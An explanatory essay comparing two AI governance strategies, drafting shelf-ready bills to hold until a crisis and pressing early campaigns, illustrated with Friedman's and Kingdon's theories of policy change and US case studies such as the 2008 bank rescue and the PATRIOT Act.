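# Shelf-ready policy proposals and early campaigns in AI governance

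## What are the two approaches?

AI governance is the work of deciding which rules the developers and users of artificial intelligence must follow, and who enforces them. Think tanks, university centres, advocacy groups and AI companies write many of the proposed rules for the most capable systems. They can't pass laws, but they can influence which proposals officials consider and how willing officials are to act. People in the field disagree about how best to do this. Some write detailed proposals and hold them until politicians want to act. Others press for a law straight away, expecting to lose but hoping that the attempt will make a later one easier.

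A small group with, say, ten staff and money for twelve months can draft a bill for a crisis that may come, or push a bill now that will very likely fail. Members of Congress introduced more than 150 AI bills in 2023 and 2024, and none became law, according to VCU RISE, an institute at Virginia Commonwealth University. The chance of a useful crisis is harder to estimate, and political moods change quickly. In September, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quoted Senator John Kennedy as saying that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterm elections and probably in the weeks after them, with the possible exception of a narrow bill of his own. Two months later, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) described an incoming Congress with an appetite for heavy regulation, although its bills would still have to get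 past a president who prefers light regulation.

A shelf-ready proposal is a policy detailed enough for officials to adopt within weeks, with a legal text, an agency to run it, a budget, and thresholds that determine whom it covers. An early campaign is organised pressure for a specific policy before it has a realistic chance of passing. Two groups may want the same law and differ only in what they do while it has little chance of passing.

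The idea of licensing advanced AI has moved through several stages of readiness. It began as little more than a sentence. The Fashion Law's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker* records that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called for an agency that would license the development of large AI models. An official who liked the idea could not have acted on it without first deciding which models need a licence, what an applicant has to show, and who pays the people who check applications.

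A white paper answers some of those questions, usually by naming an agency and estimating its running costs. The Action Plan by the company Gladstone AI, whose staff contacted more than 45 government offices, nonprofits and AI labs, is roughly at this level. The next level up is model legislation, a complete draft bill that an outside group writes for lawmakers to introduce. One example is the *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) from the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small Washington advocacy group that has since closed. The bill proposed permits for advanced AI development, monitoring of hardware, changes to civil liability, a dedicated government office and emergency powers, and its drafters matched it to one part of Gladstone's plan. In CAIP's *Model Legislation* (2025), permits depend on independent private audits. This time CAIP also provided a two-page summary, a section-by-section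 explainer, a cost estimate and a policy brief.

Drafting at this level requires decisions that a white paper can leave open. *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (Green-Lowe, 2025) describes some of the decisions made at CAIP, where Green-Lowe was executive director. The bill sets up an Office of Standards to update the technical thresholds as AI changes, and it has procedures for models that the thresholds wrongly include or exclude. The agency must publish any exemption it grants, and a deputy administrator can investigate misconduct inside it. Green-Lowe estimated that the policies would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry $1 billion a year. These are an advocate's own estimates, but they give a congressional office specific figures to dispute.

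A finished bill saves officials only the drafting. It still needs a committee hearing, a vote in each chamber of Congress and the president's signature, and then an agency has to hire staff and write regulations. Green-Lowe estimated that a bill with massive support, introduced in May 2025, might produce working rules by October 2027. "Within weeks" therefore makes sense only if something makes Congress hurry.

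### Friedman's argument

The best-known reason to expect that comes from the economist Milton Friedman. In *Capitalism and Freedom*, Friedman (1962) listed fourteen government activities that he thought unjustified, including price supports, tariffs and the peacetime military draft. In a preface to the 1982 reissue, he wrote that a book like his gives people something to argue about, but that its more basic use is to keep options open until circumstances make change necessary.

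Friedman argues that private and especially governmental arrangements suffer from "a tyranny of the status quo", so even a plainly better policy can fail to be adopted. In his view, only a crisis, actual or perceived, produces real change, and when one arrives, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He concludes that people like himself have a duty to develop alternatives to existing policies and keep them alive and available until "the politically impossible becomes politically inevitable".

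For anyone deciding how to spend a year, the choice depends almost entirely on Friedman's claim that what officials do in a crisis depends on the ideas lying around. If they improvised, or took whatever their strongest allies asked for, a good proposal written in advance would be worth little. Friedman asserts the claim in the preface and does not test it. His claim that only crises produce change is also hard to disprove, since one can find somebody who perceived a crisis before almost any large reform. Friedman himself uses the word loosely. He credits the swing of opinion toward his views to disappointment with Russia and China, Britain's troubles, the Vietnam War, inflation and high taxes, which developed over a generation rather than as a single shock. He also acknowledges that the government had dropped only one of his fourteen items.

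That one was the draft, and its history shows that keeping a proposal alive involves arguing for it as well as keeping it on record. Friedman recalls a debate at the University of Wisconsin in the late 1960s in which his opponent, Leon Keyserling, read the list aloud to make him look absurd. This worked until Keyserling reached conscription, when the students burst into applause. Friedman had already been arguing against the draft in public for some time. According to the Hoover Institution, he told a 1966 conference that the draft is a hidden tax, because a man who would enlist only for much higher pay but has to serve for a soldier's wage loses the difference. In March 1969 President Nixon put him on a fifteen-member commission on replacing the draft with a volunteer force. The political scientist John Kingdon called such groundwork "softening up."

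### The same argument applied to AI

In March 2025, a writer with the pen name JohnofCharleston brought Friedman's passage to LessWrong, an online forum used by many people who worry about advanced AI. *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change* (JohnofCharleston, 2025) says that anyone can book a meeting with congressional staff, although people outside Washington assume that policymakers are hard to reach. The meeting often goes well and many of the staff seem to agree in principle, but then nothing happens. JohnofCharleston's explanation is that the staff are waiting for an opening and think that pushing before it comes is pointless or worse, whereas outsiders suspect a hostile lobbyist.

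He treats policy change as a coordination problem. A federal bill can fail at many points, so it is safest for everyone involved to assume that nothing will pass, and nobody wants to start work on a bill that won't. A crisis gives them all the same moment to act. He cites the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed the month after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the bank rescue of 2008, which it passed three weeks after the collapse of Lehman Brothers. Both show that Congress can act quickly, but not whether it used plans that somebody had already written. He holds Friedman's view at "about 90% strength", and his reservation is about the word "only".

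JohnofCharleston therefore advises advocates to wait, work out which crises are likely and how officials will perceive them, and let pass the occasions that aren't quite good enough. When a good enough crisis comes, they should say "Called it" and point to a binder of policy proposals. He also wants them to publish their predictions beforehand, somewhere they can refer back to, so that being right about the event earns them a hearing. This goes further than Friedman, who asked only that the ideas be available.

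The warning against pushing early matters most for campaigns. Policymakers, he says, don't mind radical opinions and will happily share a few of their own, but they are put off by requests that show ignorance of how they work. Someone who asks for help moving the Overton window, the range of policies considered politically acceptable, is asking them to do things the slow way that almost never succeeds. If the visitor doesn't seem to know this, they consider the visitor "not serious". They stay friendly but take no further suggestions, so the group may never find out that it has been dismissed.

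This rests on one person's experience of Washington, and he doesn't say how many groups lost their standing this way. One reader of the post thought the danger was narrower than it sounds, because policymakers usually accept it when advocates openly try to shift opinion over time, as the conservative legal movement did. Another pointed out that the Trump administration was making many changes from outside the window without an obvious crisis. A third noted that a policymaker in a crisis should expect many binders, from groups that vary widely in honesty. Someone also asked what the plan is if no crisis comes before it is too late. That is the hardest question for people who think the first real AI disaster could be the last, and the model includes no plan for that case.

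Green-Lowe takes the rival view that companies will fight a serious AI bill whenever it appears, so waiting won't avoid their opposition, and that advocates get better at politics only by practising it. On this view, a group that skips the early campaigns will reach the crisis with a good draft bill but without the skill or allies to pass it.

In practice people mix the two, though a group of ten has to choose where to spend most of its time. Green-Lowe, who ran CAIP and is one of the sharpest critics of waiting, wrote in reply to a comment on his essay that the organisation had mainly been preparing for a crisis, by drafting its bill in advance and discussing it around Washington. His staff also asked Congress to pass the bill immediately, without much hope that it would. Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* recommends working on three things at once: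 arguments that raise political interest, policies that reduce AI risk and also serve governments' existing goals, and blueprints for when interest returns. Whittlestone, who advises the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, adds that doing all three would be a long shot for any one organisation.

### Terms from law and AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Lawmakers often identify these models with a training-compute threshold, so that the rules apply to any model trained with more than a set number of calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOPs). An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Examples include Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which OpenAI names as a partner in testing models before release.

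An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and the next president can cancel it with a signature. A statute is a law passed by the legislature, and undoing it normally takes another statute or a court ruling. A president or governor can veto a bill by refusing to sign it. Overriding a president's veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber of Congress.

Preemption means that a federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject. The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 would preempt, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that its preemption of state laws would make it do more harm than good as written.

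### Four tests

Four questions can be used to compare a drafted plan with a campaign. The most obvious is whether officials adopted the policy, as a statute, an order or an agency rule. It also matters whether they used the prepared text or something similar, because many groups will claim credit for an idea once it becomes law.

Counting only whether a policy was adopted would overstate the success of the people who worked on it if the policy didn't last. For example, President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

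A lesson counts if it changed a later bill or campaign, but it counts for less if people could have learned it from a few conversations with legislative staff.

The money and staff time spent on the attempt are fairly easy to add up. Lost goodwill is harder to measure, and so is the opposition that a first bill may stir up against the next one.

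## What does Kingdon's model say about preparing before a window opens?

Friedman expected officials in a crisis to use the ideas that were lying around, but he said little about how an idea becomes usable. John Kingdon studied that process in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Between 1976 and 1979 he conducted nearly 250 interviews with people who worked on federal health and transport policy, to learn why officials take up some subjects and remedies and ignore the rest. Advocates who prefer to wait and those who prefer to campaign can both cite his answer, which academics call the multiple streams framework.

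### The garbage can

Kingdon took the core of his theory from a 1972 article by Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen on how organisations such as universities make choices. They doubted the usual account, in which managers notice a problem, compare the possible remedies and pick the best one. They were describing organisations whose members have unclear goals and too little time, drift in and out of decisions, and don't fully understand how the organisation works. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, add ambiguity to the list, meaning that people can see the same problem in more than one way.

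In such an organisation, problems, solutions, participants and occasions for a decision arise separately. Cohen and his colleagues compared each occasion to a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have. Suppose the university calls a meeting about falling enrolment. A department might offer the computing centre it had already wanted for years as a solution, arguing that it would attract students.

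Kingdon thought that Washington worked in much the same way. In extracts from his book on the University of Utah's page *Garbage Can*, he explains that people promote solutions out of self-interest, for example to keep a job or enlarge their unit. He also quotes the 1972 article's description of "solutions looking for issues to which they might be the answer". AI policies that a think tank has prepared in advance fit that description well, whatever the think tank's motives.

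### The three streams

For the federal government, Kingdon reduced the four ingredients to three streams. The problem stream is the competition among issues for the attention of officials, who take only a few seriously. Changes in statistics, complaints about existing programmes and focusing events such as disasters all help to decide which ones. But on a crowded agenda, even a major event may not hold attention unless it reinforces a problem "already in the back of people's minds", according to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) in *Multiple streams analysis*.

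Thomas Birkland reached a similar conclusion in 1998. He found that focusing events don't automatically open a window, according to *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026), a review of this research for the Brookings Institution. Whether one opens depends partly on how clear the causes and harms are, and on whether organised groups are ready to mobilise. That counts against simply waiting for an AI accident. If few people have heard that a model might help somebody make a biological weapon, an attempt to make one that way may look like just one person's crime.

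In Kingdon's policy stream, specialists such as researchers, congressional staff, budget officials, academics and interest group analysts develop remedies. They work slowly, and the public can lose interest within weeks, so they usually can't start from nothing when officials become interested. Many of their remedies began as answers to a different problem.

The politics stream consists of elections, changes of personnel, pressure from interest groups and what politicians take to be the national mood. Politicians reach agreement by bargaining, whereas specialists rely mainly on persuasion. Cairney and Zahariadis note that policymakers often gain a motive to act only after a change of government or a shift in the balance of Congress.

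Kingdon's term for joining the streams is coupling. The Global Family Research Project's *Evaluation Based on Theories of the Policy Process*, written for people who assess advocacy work, says that at least two streams must come together for successful agenda setting. Kingdon distinguished the subjects officials are discussing from those they are about to decide on. A problem or a political change alone can put a subject on the first list, but the subject is much more likely to reach the second if somebody joins all three streams, which requires a ready solution.

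A policy entrepreneur may be a politician, a civil servant, a lobbyist or an academic. Kingdon thought that successful ones have a claim to a hearing, political connections or negotiating skill, and great persistence. They also need luck. He compared them to surfers, who can be ready for a big wave but can't make one.

### How windows open and close

A change in the problem stream or the politics stream can open a policy window. After a bridge collapse or a sharp rise in hospital costs, officials look for a measure that would plausibly have helped. After an election, the winners look for proposals that fit their programme, and then for problems those proposals could solve. An AI group therefore needs more than one way to present the same bill. A permit system might appeal after an accident because it would have caught the dangerous model, and after an election because the winners had promised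 to stand up to large technology companies.

Some windows open on known dates, such as elections, annual budgets and the renewal of expiring programmes, and a group can plan its year around them. People in AI policy knew years ahead that the United States would hold midterm elections in November 2026, though not who would win. Other windows open unpredictably, after accidents, scandals or sudden resignations. *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* (Cairney and Jones, 2016) reports that Michael Howlett compared the two kinds with Canadian data in 1998 and found routine windows far more common than random ones. His data cover one country, and a rare disaster may still produce a bigger change than several elections, but a group that plans only for disasters ignores most of its opportunities.

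Kingdon gave several reasons why windows close. Officials may feel that they have dealt with the problem, even if they have done very little. They may try to act, fail, and decide not to spend more time on it. The event that opened the window may drop out of the news, or sympathetic officials may leave their jobs. Sometimes a window closes because nobody has a workable proposal, which is the problem shelf-ready work is meant to solve. A finished bill does much less about the other causes. If officials pass a weak measure first, the better bill may have to wait for another window.

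Advocates also need to prepare more than the text of a bill. Georg Winkel and Sina Leipold argued in 2016 that advocates must prepare the connection between problem and solution before the window opens (quoted in Hudson, *Policy Windows*). Officials who have never heard why compute thresholds matter may not see, in the middle of a crisis, that a bill built on thresholds addresses it.

### Which ideas survive

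Kingdon compared the policy stream to the "primeval soup" in which molecules floated before life began. Ideas bump into each other, combine and mostly disappear. The survivors tend to meet five criteria, which Cairney and Zahariadis take from his book:

- Technical feasibility: the policy would work if somebody carried it out.
- Value acceptability: it fits the values of the specialists in the field.
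- Tolerable cost: the government can afford it, which often means a slimmed-down version.
- Public acceptability: the public, or the part of it that matters for the issue, would accept it.
- Political receptivity: elected officials have a reasonable chance of agreeing.

Careful drafting helps most with feasibility and cost because it gives a sceptical official something specific to check, as the Center for AI Policy's permit bill did. It helps much less with objections based on values. If most specialists think the government shouldn't license software, a longer bill won't change their minds.

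How demanding each criterion is depends on the policy and the country. Nikolaos Zahariadis compared privatisations and found that technical feasibility was less of an issue for British telecoms than for British rail. Cairney and Jones also cite a 2008 study of China by Xufeng Zhu in which technical infeasibility helped bring about change, which almost contradicts Kingdon. An idea can fail one of the criteria and still become law, so they are best treated as a list of likely objections.

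### Softening up

Few new ideas meet all five criteria at first. Softening up means changing an idea, and people's opinion of it, until it meets them. In Kingdon's account, specialists try out ideas over lunch, circulate papers, publish articles, hold hearings, testify, and draft and push bills. When people object, the specialists amend the proposal and try again. Kingdon says this often takes years and may never end, but warns that without it a proposal is likely to be ignored, even at a good moment.

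One of Kingdon's cases concerned charging barge companies for using American rivers and canals. The Army Corps of Engineers had worked on the inland waterways since 1824, with most of the cost paid from general taxes. By the 1970s barges were competing directly for bulk cargo with railways, which had to pay for their own track. Several presidents had asked for a waterway charge without success.

In 1976 the Senate held hearings on replacing a large lock and dam. According to an account by the journalist T. R. Reid, retold by the Eno Center for Transportation, Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico was bored and began asking every witness about charging barges to use the waterways. His state had little reason to defend the barge subsidy, because western shippers beyond the reach of the waterways depended on railways and gained nothing from it. The barge industry badly wanted the new lock, so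 supporters of a charge could offer the lock in exchange. This created an occasion to decide on an old idea.

The idea also changed along the way. In 1977 the Senate passed a version with user charges, and the Joint Committee on Taxation (1977) summarised the comments on it. A Treasury official listed options including a fuel tax, tolls and lock fees. Another comment raised the possibility of a fuel tax alone, phased in over up to ten years. President Carter was meanwhile fighting Congress over dozens of water projects he considered wasteful. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *History of the Harbor Maintenance Trust Fund*, he finally agreed with Congress on a barge fuel tax. The 1978 act that created the tax also authorised the new lock. The tax began at 4 cents a gallon in 1980 and rose in steps to 10 cents.

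This case involved no disaster or mass campaign. Specialists had known about the charge for decades before Domenici coupled it to a routine decision about an ageing lock, and Congress then settled for a mild form of it. The case supports working quietly and keeping a proposal flexible. But few voters had strong feelings about barges, and the railways had money at stake in the outcome. A law on advanced AI would affect far more people, and its supporters have no obvious equivalent of the lock to offer the companies.

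### Support for waiting and for campaigning

Kingdon comes closest to the binder theory when he writes that advocates "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand" until a suitable problem or political change comes along. JohnofCharleston recommends almost exactly this to AI advocates. A bill that nobody will pass this year may therefore be worth drafting, because a window can close before anyone could write a good bill.

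Kingdon's description of softening up is much more favorable to campaigners. He lists "bills introduced, speeches made" among the ordinary steps by which an idea becomes acceptable. On this view, a failed bill is still useful if it exposed an objection that its authors could fix, or made the next version less strange to readers. JohnofCharleston's warning that early requests make a group look unserious doesn't fit easily with this, because Kingdon's specialists make early requests all the time, although they already know the people they are asking.

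Kingdon doesn't say how much of the softening up has to be public. He names the general public as one audience, along with narrower publics and specialists, but gives no rule for dividing time among them. Lunches with committee staff may be enough for a proposal on barge fuel. A permit system for AI could require years of public argument, or it could need only a few senators who already trust the drafters. The metaphor of softening suggests that an idea becomes more acceptable the more people hear of it, but a loud campaign can also prompt opponents to organise.

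There is a little evidence on AI in particular. Signé describes a 2024 study by Daniel Schiff that compared attention to AI on social media with attention to it in Congress. For AI in general, public attention led policymakers' attention. When Schiff separated the topics, public attention influenced the congressional agenda on the economic side of AI but not on its ethical side, even though policymakers were paying more attention to ethics. A public campaign about jobs may therefore move Congress more than one about fairness. It's unclear whether warnings of catastrophe would influence Congress, and members who start talking about a subject may still be far from voting for a bill.

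### How well the model has held up

In a 2016 review, Jones and colleagues found 1,933 publications since 2000 that cited Kingdon's framework, but only 311 that applied it. Of those 311, 34% discussed all five main parts (the three streams, windows and entrepreneurs), 88% used qualitative methods, and 39 studies stated clear hypotheses. DeLeo and colleagues repeated the search for 2014 to 2022 and found 3,459 articles that cited the framework and 334 that applied it.

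The popularity of the framework is therefore weak evidence that it's right. Cairney and Jones read 41 articles, most of which Zahariadis, a leading user of the framework, had picked out as examples of its use. Only three tested hypotheses, and one of those called them propositions. The three differed in subject and method, so their results can't be combined into a general test of the framework.

In one of the three, Scott Robinson and Warren Eller surveyed people involved in preventing violence in Texas schools. They found that the same people took part in defining the problem and proposing solutions, so the streams weren't separate, as Kingdon's model assumes they are. Cairney and Zahariadis themselves suggest that attention to a problem may rise and last only when policymakers know that a solution exists. If they are right, a shelf-ready proposal could help open a window as well as make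 use of one.

Defenders reply that Kingdon separated the streams to make them easier to analyse, and never claimed they didn't interact. Mukherjee and Howlett (2015), in *Who Is a Stream*, try to preserve the distinction by matching each stream to a type of group. Experts who share an understanding of the issue define the problem, supporters of a particular policy tool promote solutions, and coalitions of advocates fight over the politics.

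That division of labour is hard to apply to AI policy. Small advocacy groups often use the same few staff to describe the danger, draft the bill and lobby for it. The largest companies can do all three on a much bigger scale. Signé cites work by Shaleen Khanal and colleagues, who call big technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs" because they promote some problems over others, offer their own products as solutions and pay for lobbying and research. If a small group waits for the streams to meet by chance, a company may bring them together first.

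Critics also complain that the model explains events only afterward. A researcher can always say that the streams came together if a law passes, or that something was missing if it fails. *The garbage can model*, a chapter on the theory behind Kingdon's, reports the criticism that it labels events without explaining them, and says it explains when an agenda changes better than how or why. Weible and Cairney call the flexible metaphor a weakness, although most people consider it the framework's strength.

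The best reply has been to make testable predictions. Cairney and Zahariadis proposed, for example, that a policy has a better chance when voters associate the issue with the governing party and organised opposition is limited. A researcher can check both conditions before the vote. DeLeo and colleagues describe an international network of scholars who now work from shared hypotheses of this kind. This makes the framework more scientific, but nobody has shown that it can forecast which year a given bill will pass. It is more useful to an advocacy group as a checklist of what its proposal still lacks.

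Another objection is that large changes happen without a crisis. This applies more to Friedman than to Kingdon, who always said that elections and budgets could open windows too. But some changes seem to need no window at all. Researchers who study institutions have described rules that shift gradually over many years until they amount to a new policy.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones also offer a rival account of sudden change. The textbook chapter *Punctuated Equilibrium* explains their theory that most policies barely change for long periods, because decision-makers can't consider every issue at once, and a few then change quickly and dramatically. The change may begin when advocates take the issue to a different legislature, agency or court whose members are less attached to the existing policy and may accept a radical idea with little softening up. In American tobacco policy, much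 of the activity came from legal theories that Mississippi's attorney general promoted and others copied.

Cairney and Jones think that Kingdon's slow process describes some cases and the other theory's faster process describes others. A small AI group could therefore take its bill to a state whose legislators have fewer fixed opinions about it, instead of spending another year softening up Congress.

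### From attention to adoption

Kingdon set out to explain which subjects officials take seriously, but an advocate also wants to know how proposals get adopted. Signé's review covers this by drawing on Nicole Herweg and colleagues, who in 2015 split coupling into two stages. In agenda coupling, an entrepreneur joins a problem to a remedy to produce a proposal that officials will consider. In decision coupling, politicians build a majority for it, and vetoes, party discipline and the number of seats matter much more. A group can do the first stage well and have nobody who is good at the second.

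Camilla Bakken Øvald revised this account in 2024. She found that the first stage may produce only a commitment to act, with the details worked out later. Cairney and Jones had seen the same pattern in several earlier studies, in which governments adopted a vague solution and somebody then had to find a precise one, sometimes at another level of government. This weakens the claim that a proposal must be complete before a window opens. It also suggests that complete proposals can be useful later, since officials who have promised to "do something about AI" will soon need a definition, an agency and a budget.

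Signé's example from Mexico seems to support persistent campaigning. Between 2008 and 2020, more than 100 attempts to strengthen the national tobacco law failed, largely because the government had close ties to the industry. Meanwhile, advocates ran national surveys and tested whether smoke-free places and advertising bans would work. When they found that health arguments didn't persuade everyone, they turned to legal and economic arguments and the protection of young people. In 2018 Mexicans elected a president with a majority in the legislature, and advocates framed their case in his political language. The law passed in 2022. Even with a friendlier government, that took about four years, a long time for a window in Kingdon's sense.

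In Malawi, officials prepared by putting a smaller policy into practice. In 2011 the health ministry developed a simplified HIV treatment programme for a country short of laboratories and medical staff. By 2014 it was technically ready to offer treatment to everyone with HIV, but international donors resisted because of the cost. Supporters worked through technical committees and brought in civil society groups, which softened some of the early opposition. After the World Health Organization recommended universal treatment in 2015 and 2016, Malawi adopted it quickly. Officials already had working pilots, and they had not needed a large public campaign or many failed bills to get there.

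Signé concludes that people in both countries created the conditions for change rather than waiting for them. But he chose the cases to illustrate his framework, and both ended in success. In Mexico, the election may have mattered far more than the hundred failed attempts before it. Testing this would require comparing Mexico with a country where a similar government came to power but no one had spent a decade preparing a tobacco law.

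## Do crises adopt plans prepared in advance?

JohnofCharleston cited the PATRIOT Act and the 2008 bank rescue to show that Congress can act quickly after a shock. Some people preparing for an AI crisis also expect a hurried Congress to pass whatever somebody has already written. The blogger gabsherm argues in *The Pre-Positioning Problem* that existing proposals, relationships and trusted people determine the content of crisis laws "almost entirely". gabsherm's evidence is the same two laws and a 2022 act on reporting cyberattacks.

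These cases are more complicated than short summaries suggest. It helps to compare what text existed beforehand, who had campaigned for it, which officials championed it, how long Congress took, and how well the result worked.

### The bank rescue of 2008

According to gabsherm, the rescue grew out of a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months before the crisis. This confuses the proposal with an earlier memo, which Phillip Swagel and Neel Kashkari wrote at the Treasury after the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008. Swagel (2009) recalls that the memo went through more than a dozen versions that March and April. Bank Director's *Break the Glass* says that Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, took both men to see Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, in April. They had named the plan after a fire alarm behind glass.

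The memo listed four things the government could do if banks ran short of capital, the cushion that absorbs their losses. It could buy their bad mortgage assets, insure those assets, refinance risky mortgages with a government guarantee, or buy stakes in the banks. Swagel and Kashkari imagined a fund of $500 billion.

People in the financial markets had kept suggesting that the Treasury buy the bad assets, but nobody campaigned publicly for it, and the Treasury didn't ask Congress for the money. The economy was still growing, and Swagel thought it unimaginable that Congress would agree. Jester, Nason and Norton (2018), who all worked on the rescue, also recall in *Bank Capital, Phase 1* a fear that asking for emergency powers and being refused might cause the collapse they wanted to prevent, a risk that an AI group doesn't run when it loses a vote.

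Lehman Brothers failed on Monday, September 15, and on Saturday the 20th the Treasury sent Congress a three-page draft asking for $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets. The draft let the secretary set the terms and barred any court from reviewing his decisions. Members of Congress were furious about the bar on court review, and the final act created a special inspector general and an oversight panel, among other checks. Swagel later called the sparseness of the draft a communications mistake. The House rejected a negotiated version by 228 votes to 205 on September 29, and the S&P 500 share index fell almost 9% that day. The House passed an amended bill on October 3, 18 days after Lehman's failure.

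The Treasury then dropped the plan it had asked Congress to fund. It would have had to price more than 20,000 mortgage-backed securities, and advisers did not expect to hold even small test auctions until December. Investing in the banks was faster. Jester and colleagues also calculated that a dollar of new capital could support $8 to $12 of lending, whereas a dollar spent on assets bought only a dollar of assets. Officials could switch because the final act let the secretary buy any financial instrument he judged necessary for market stability, after consulting the Fed chairman. Ten days after the act passed, they presented the capital programme to nine large banks.

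So the spring memo did contain the policy the Treasury eventually used, but as one of four options, and Paulson preferred another. Its value was that officials had already thought through the alternatives. The most helpful part of the act itself was a loosely worded definition. A bill that settled every procedure for asset auctions in advance could have left them stuck with that slower method.

Jester and colleagues report that the government committed $250 billion to the bank programmes and got back $275 billion. They believe the capital injections may have prevented scores of bank failures, though they are judging their own work. They also concede that helping banks the public blamed for the crisis violated many people's sense of fairness. In April 2009 the Congressional Oversight Panel (2009) was still asking what the Treasury's strategy was.

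The Treasury also had a finished blueprint that year for reorganising financial regulation, which it published on March 31 after asking for public comments on the subject since the previous October. But Swagel recalls that in September everyone knew this was no time to propose fundamental changes to regulation. Staff only tried to make sure that the emergency measures didn't conflict with the blueprint. A permit system for advanced AI is more like that blueprint than the bailout, so officials may put it off even in a crisis about advanced AI.

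### Surveillance powers after September 11

The USA PATRIOT Act fits the theory better. Many of its surveillance powers were older than the September 11 attacks. Since 1986, criminal investigators had been able to get roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone, and the act extended them to foreign intelligence cases. In 2000, the Clinton administration had asked Congress to make the rules on recording whom people call clearly cover internet traffic, and the act did this.

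The Justice Department and the FBI had wanted several of the powers in the USA PATRIOT Act for years, but civil liberties groups and some conservatives had helped defeat earlier requests. Attorney General John Ashcroft sent Congress a draft on September 19, 2001, eight days after the 9/11 attacks. The House Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a narrower bill, but House leaders replaced it with a text closer to what the administration wanted. President Bush signed the act on October 26, 45 days after the attacks.

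It's much harder to say that the act worked. It helped intelligence officers and criminal investigators share information, which had been a weakness. But the government used one section to justify collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, said it had found no case in which that programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

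Birkland (2009) writes that attacks with mass casualties create political pressure to "do something", and asks whether officials learn the correct lessons from them. Adopting a ready draft relieves that pressure whether or not the draft addresses what went wrong. The same could happen after an AI disaster, when a company or a security agency may have the most convenient draft.

Congress did limit the damage by setting many of the surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. It later made most of them permanent, but only after another debate. If advocates seek a lasting AI law from a hurried Congress, some members will probably ask for an expiry date.

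### The cyber reporting law after SolarWinds

In December 2020 the public learned that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in software updates from SolarWinds, a company whose customers included many federal agencies. The security firm FireEye had found the breach and disclosed it voluntarily. No general federal law required companies that run critical infrastructure to tell the government about such attacks.

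The Cyberspace Solarium Commission had already recommended one. Congress had created the commission in 2018 and put four of its own members on it, including both chairmen, Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher. The commission published more than 80 recommendations in March 2020, nine months before the hack became public, and later released draft legislation for many of them. The members who would have to persuade Congress to adopt the proposals had therefore helped write them, an advantage few outside groups have.

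Even so, the reporting law took 15 months to pass. In December 2021 negotiators left it out of the annual defence bill. By the time President Biden signed it in March 2022, as part of a large spending bill, a ransomware attack had shut down the Colonial Pipeline and Russia had invaded Ukraine, so it is hard to say how much SolarWinds contributed to its passage. The act requires companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but these requirements take effect only once the federal cybersecurity agency has written detailed rules. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline for finishing them.

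By gabsherm's figures, the government carried out roughly 80% of the commission's recommendations over the following five years. The SolarWinds hack can't explain all of this. By December 11, 2020, two days before the hack became news, both chambers had passed a defence bill containing about two dozen of the recommendations, including one that created a national cyber director in the White House. The commission got its biggest batch of results from this bill, which Congress passes every year.

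### The pandemic plan that Congress didn't fund

In September 2021 the White House published a plan to prepare the United States for the next pandemic. It set specific goals and would have spent $65.3 billion over seven to ten years on faster vaccines, better tests, early warning and protective equipment. A central office modelled on the management of the Apollo moon programme would have overseen the work. The White House asked Congress for at least $15 billion to start.

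The Biden administration's pandemic preparedness plan seemed well placed to win funding. COVID-19 had already killed more than 600,000 Americans. A bipartisan commission on biodefence had called for its own "Apollo Program" in January 2021, and a lobbying group called Guarding Against Pandemics was pressing Congress for the money. The president's science adviser, Eric Lander, championed the plan. But Democrats put pandemic money into their large social spending bill, where it competed with childcare, climate and health insurance, and the bill died in the Senate. Lander resigned in February 2022 over his treatment of staff.

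Congress did pass a smaller law, the PREVENT Pandemics Act, at the end of that year. It created a permanent White House office for pandemic preparedness but fell far short of the proposed spending. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), an essay on LessWrong, uses the pandemic as an example of enormous harm that led to little prevention. It lists stockpiles of protective equipment, wastewater monitoring and cleaner indoor air as affordable measures that society has mostly neglected.

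The choice of bill, the loss of a champion and exhaustion are all possible explanations, and a single case can't show which mattered most. The plan also came after Congress had spent trillions of dollars on relief. The political scientist Thomas Birkland had also seen relief come first after floods and earthquakes.

### When disasters change policy

Birkland's earlier research found that a focusing event doesn't open a policy window by itself. A 2007 review of his *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) notes that he separates policy learning from policy change, since officials can pass a law without understanding what went wrong. Birkland argues that turning attention to a disaster into new policy requires media coverage, an issue that matters to much of the public, advocacy groups, and existing policy ideas. The pandemic plan had all of these to some degree, so they don't guarantee success.

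His work on natural disasters shows how a prepared idea can fail to be adopted after a crisis. Engineers and other specialists have long favoured mitigation, which means reducing damage beforehand, for example by tightening building codes or keeping houses off floodplains. After a flood, residents and local officials want relief money and a quick return to normal. Rebuilding is the best time to make a town safer, but it is also when people think least about the next disaster. Peter May, another political scientist, called mitigation a "policy without publics" because it has experts but no popular movement behind it.

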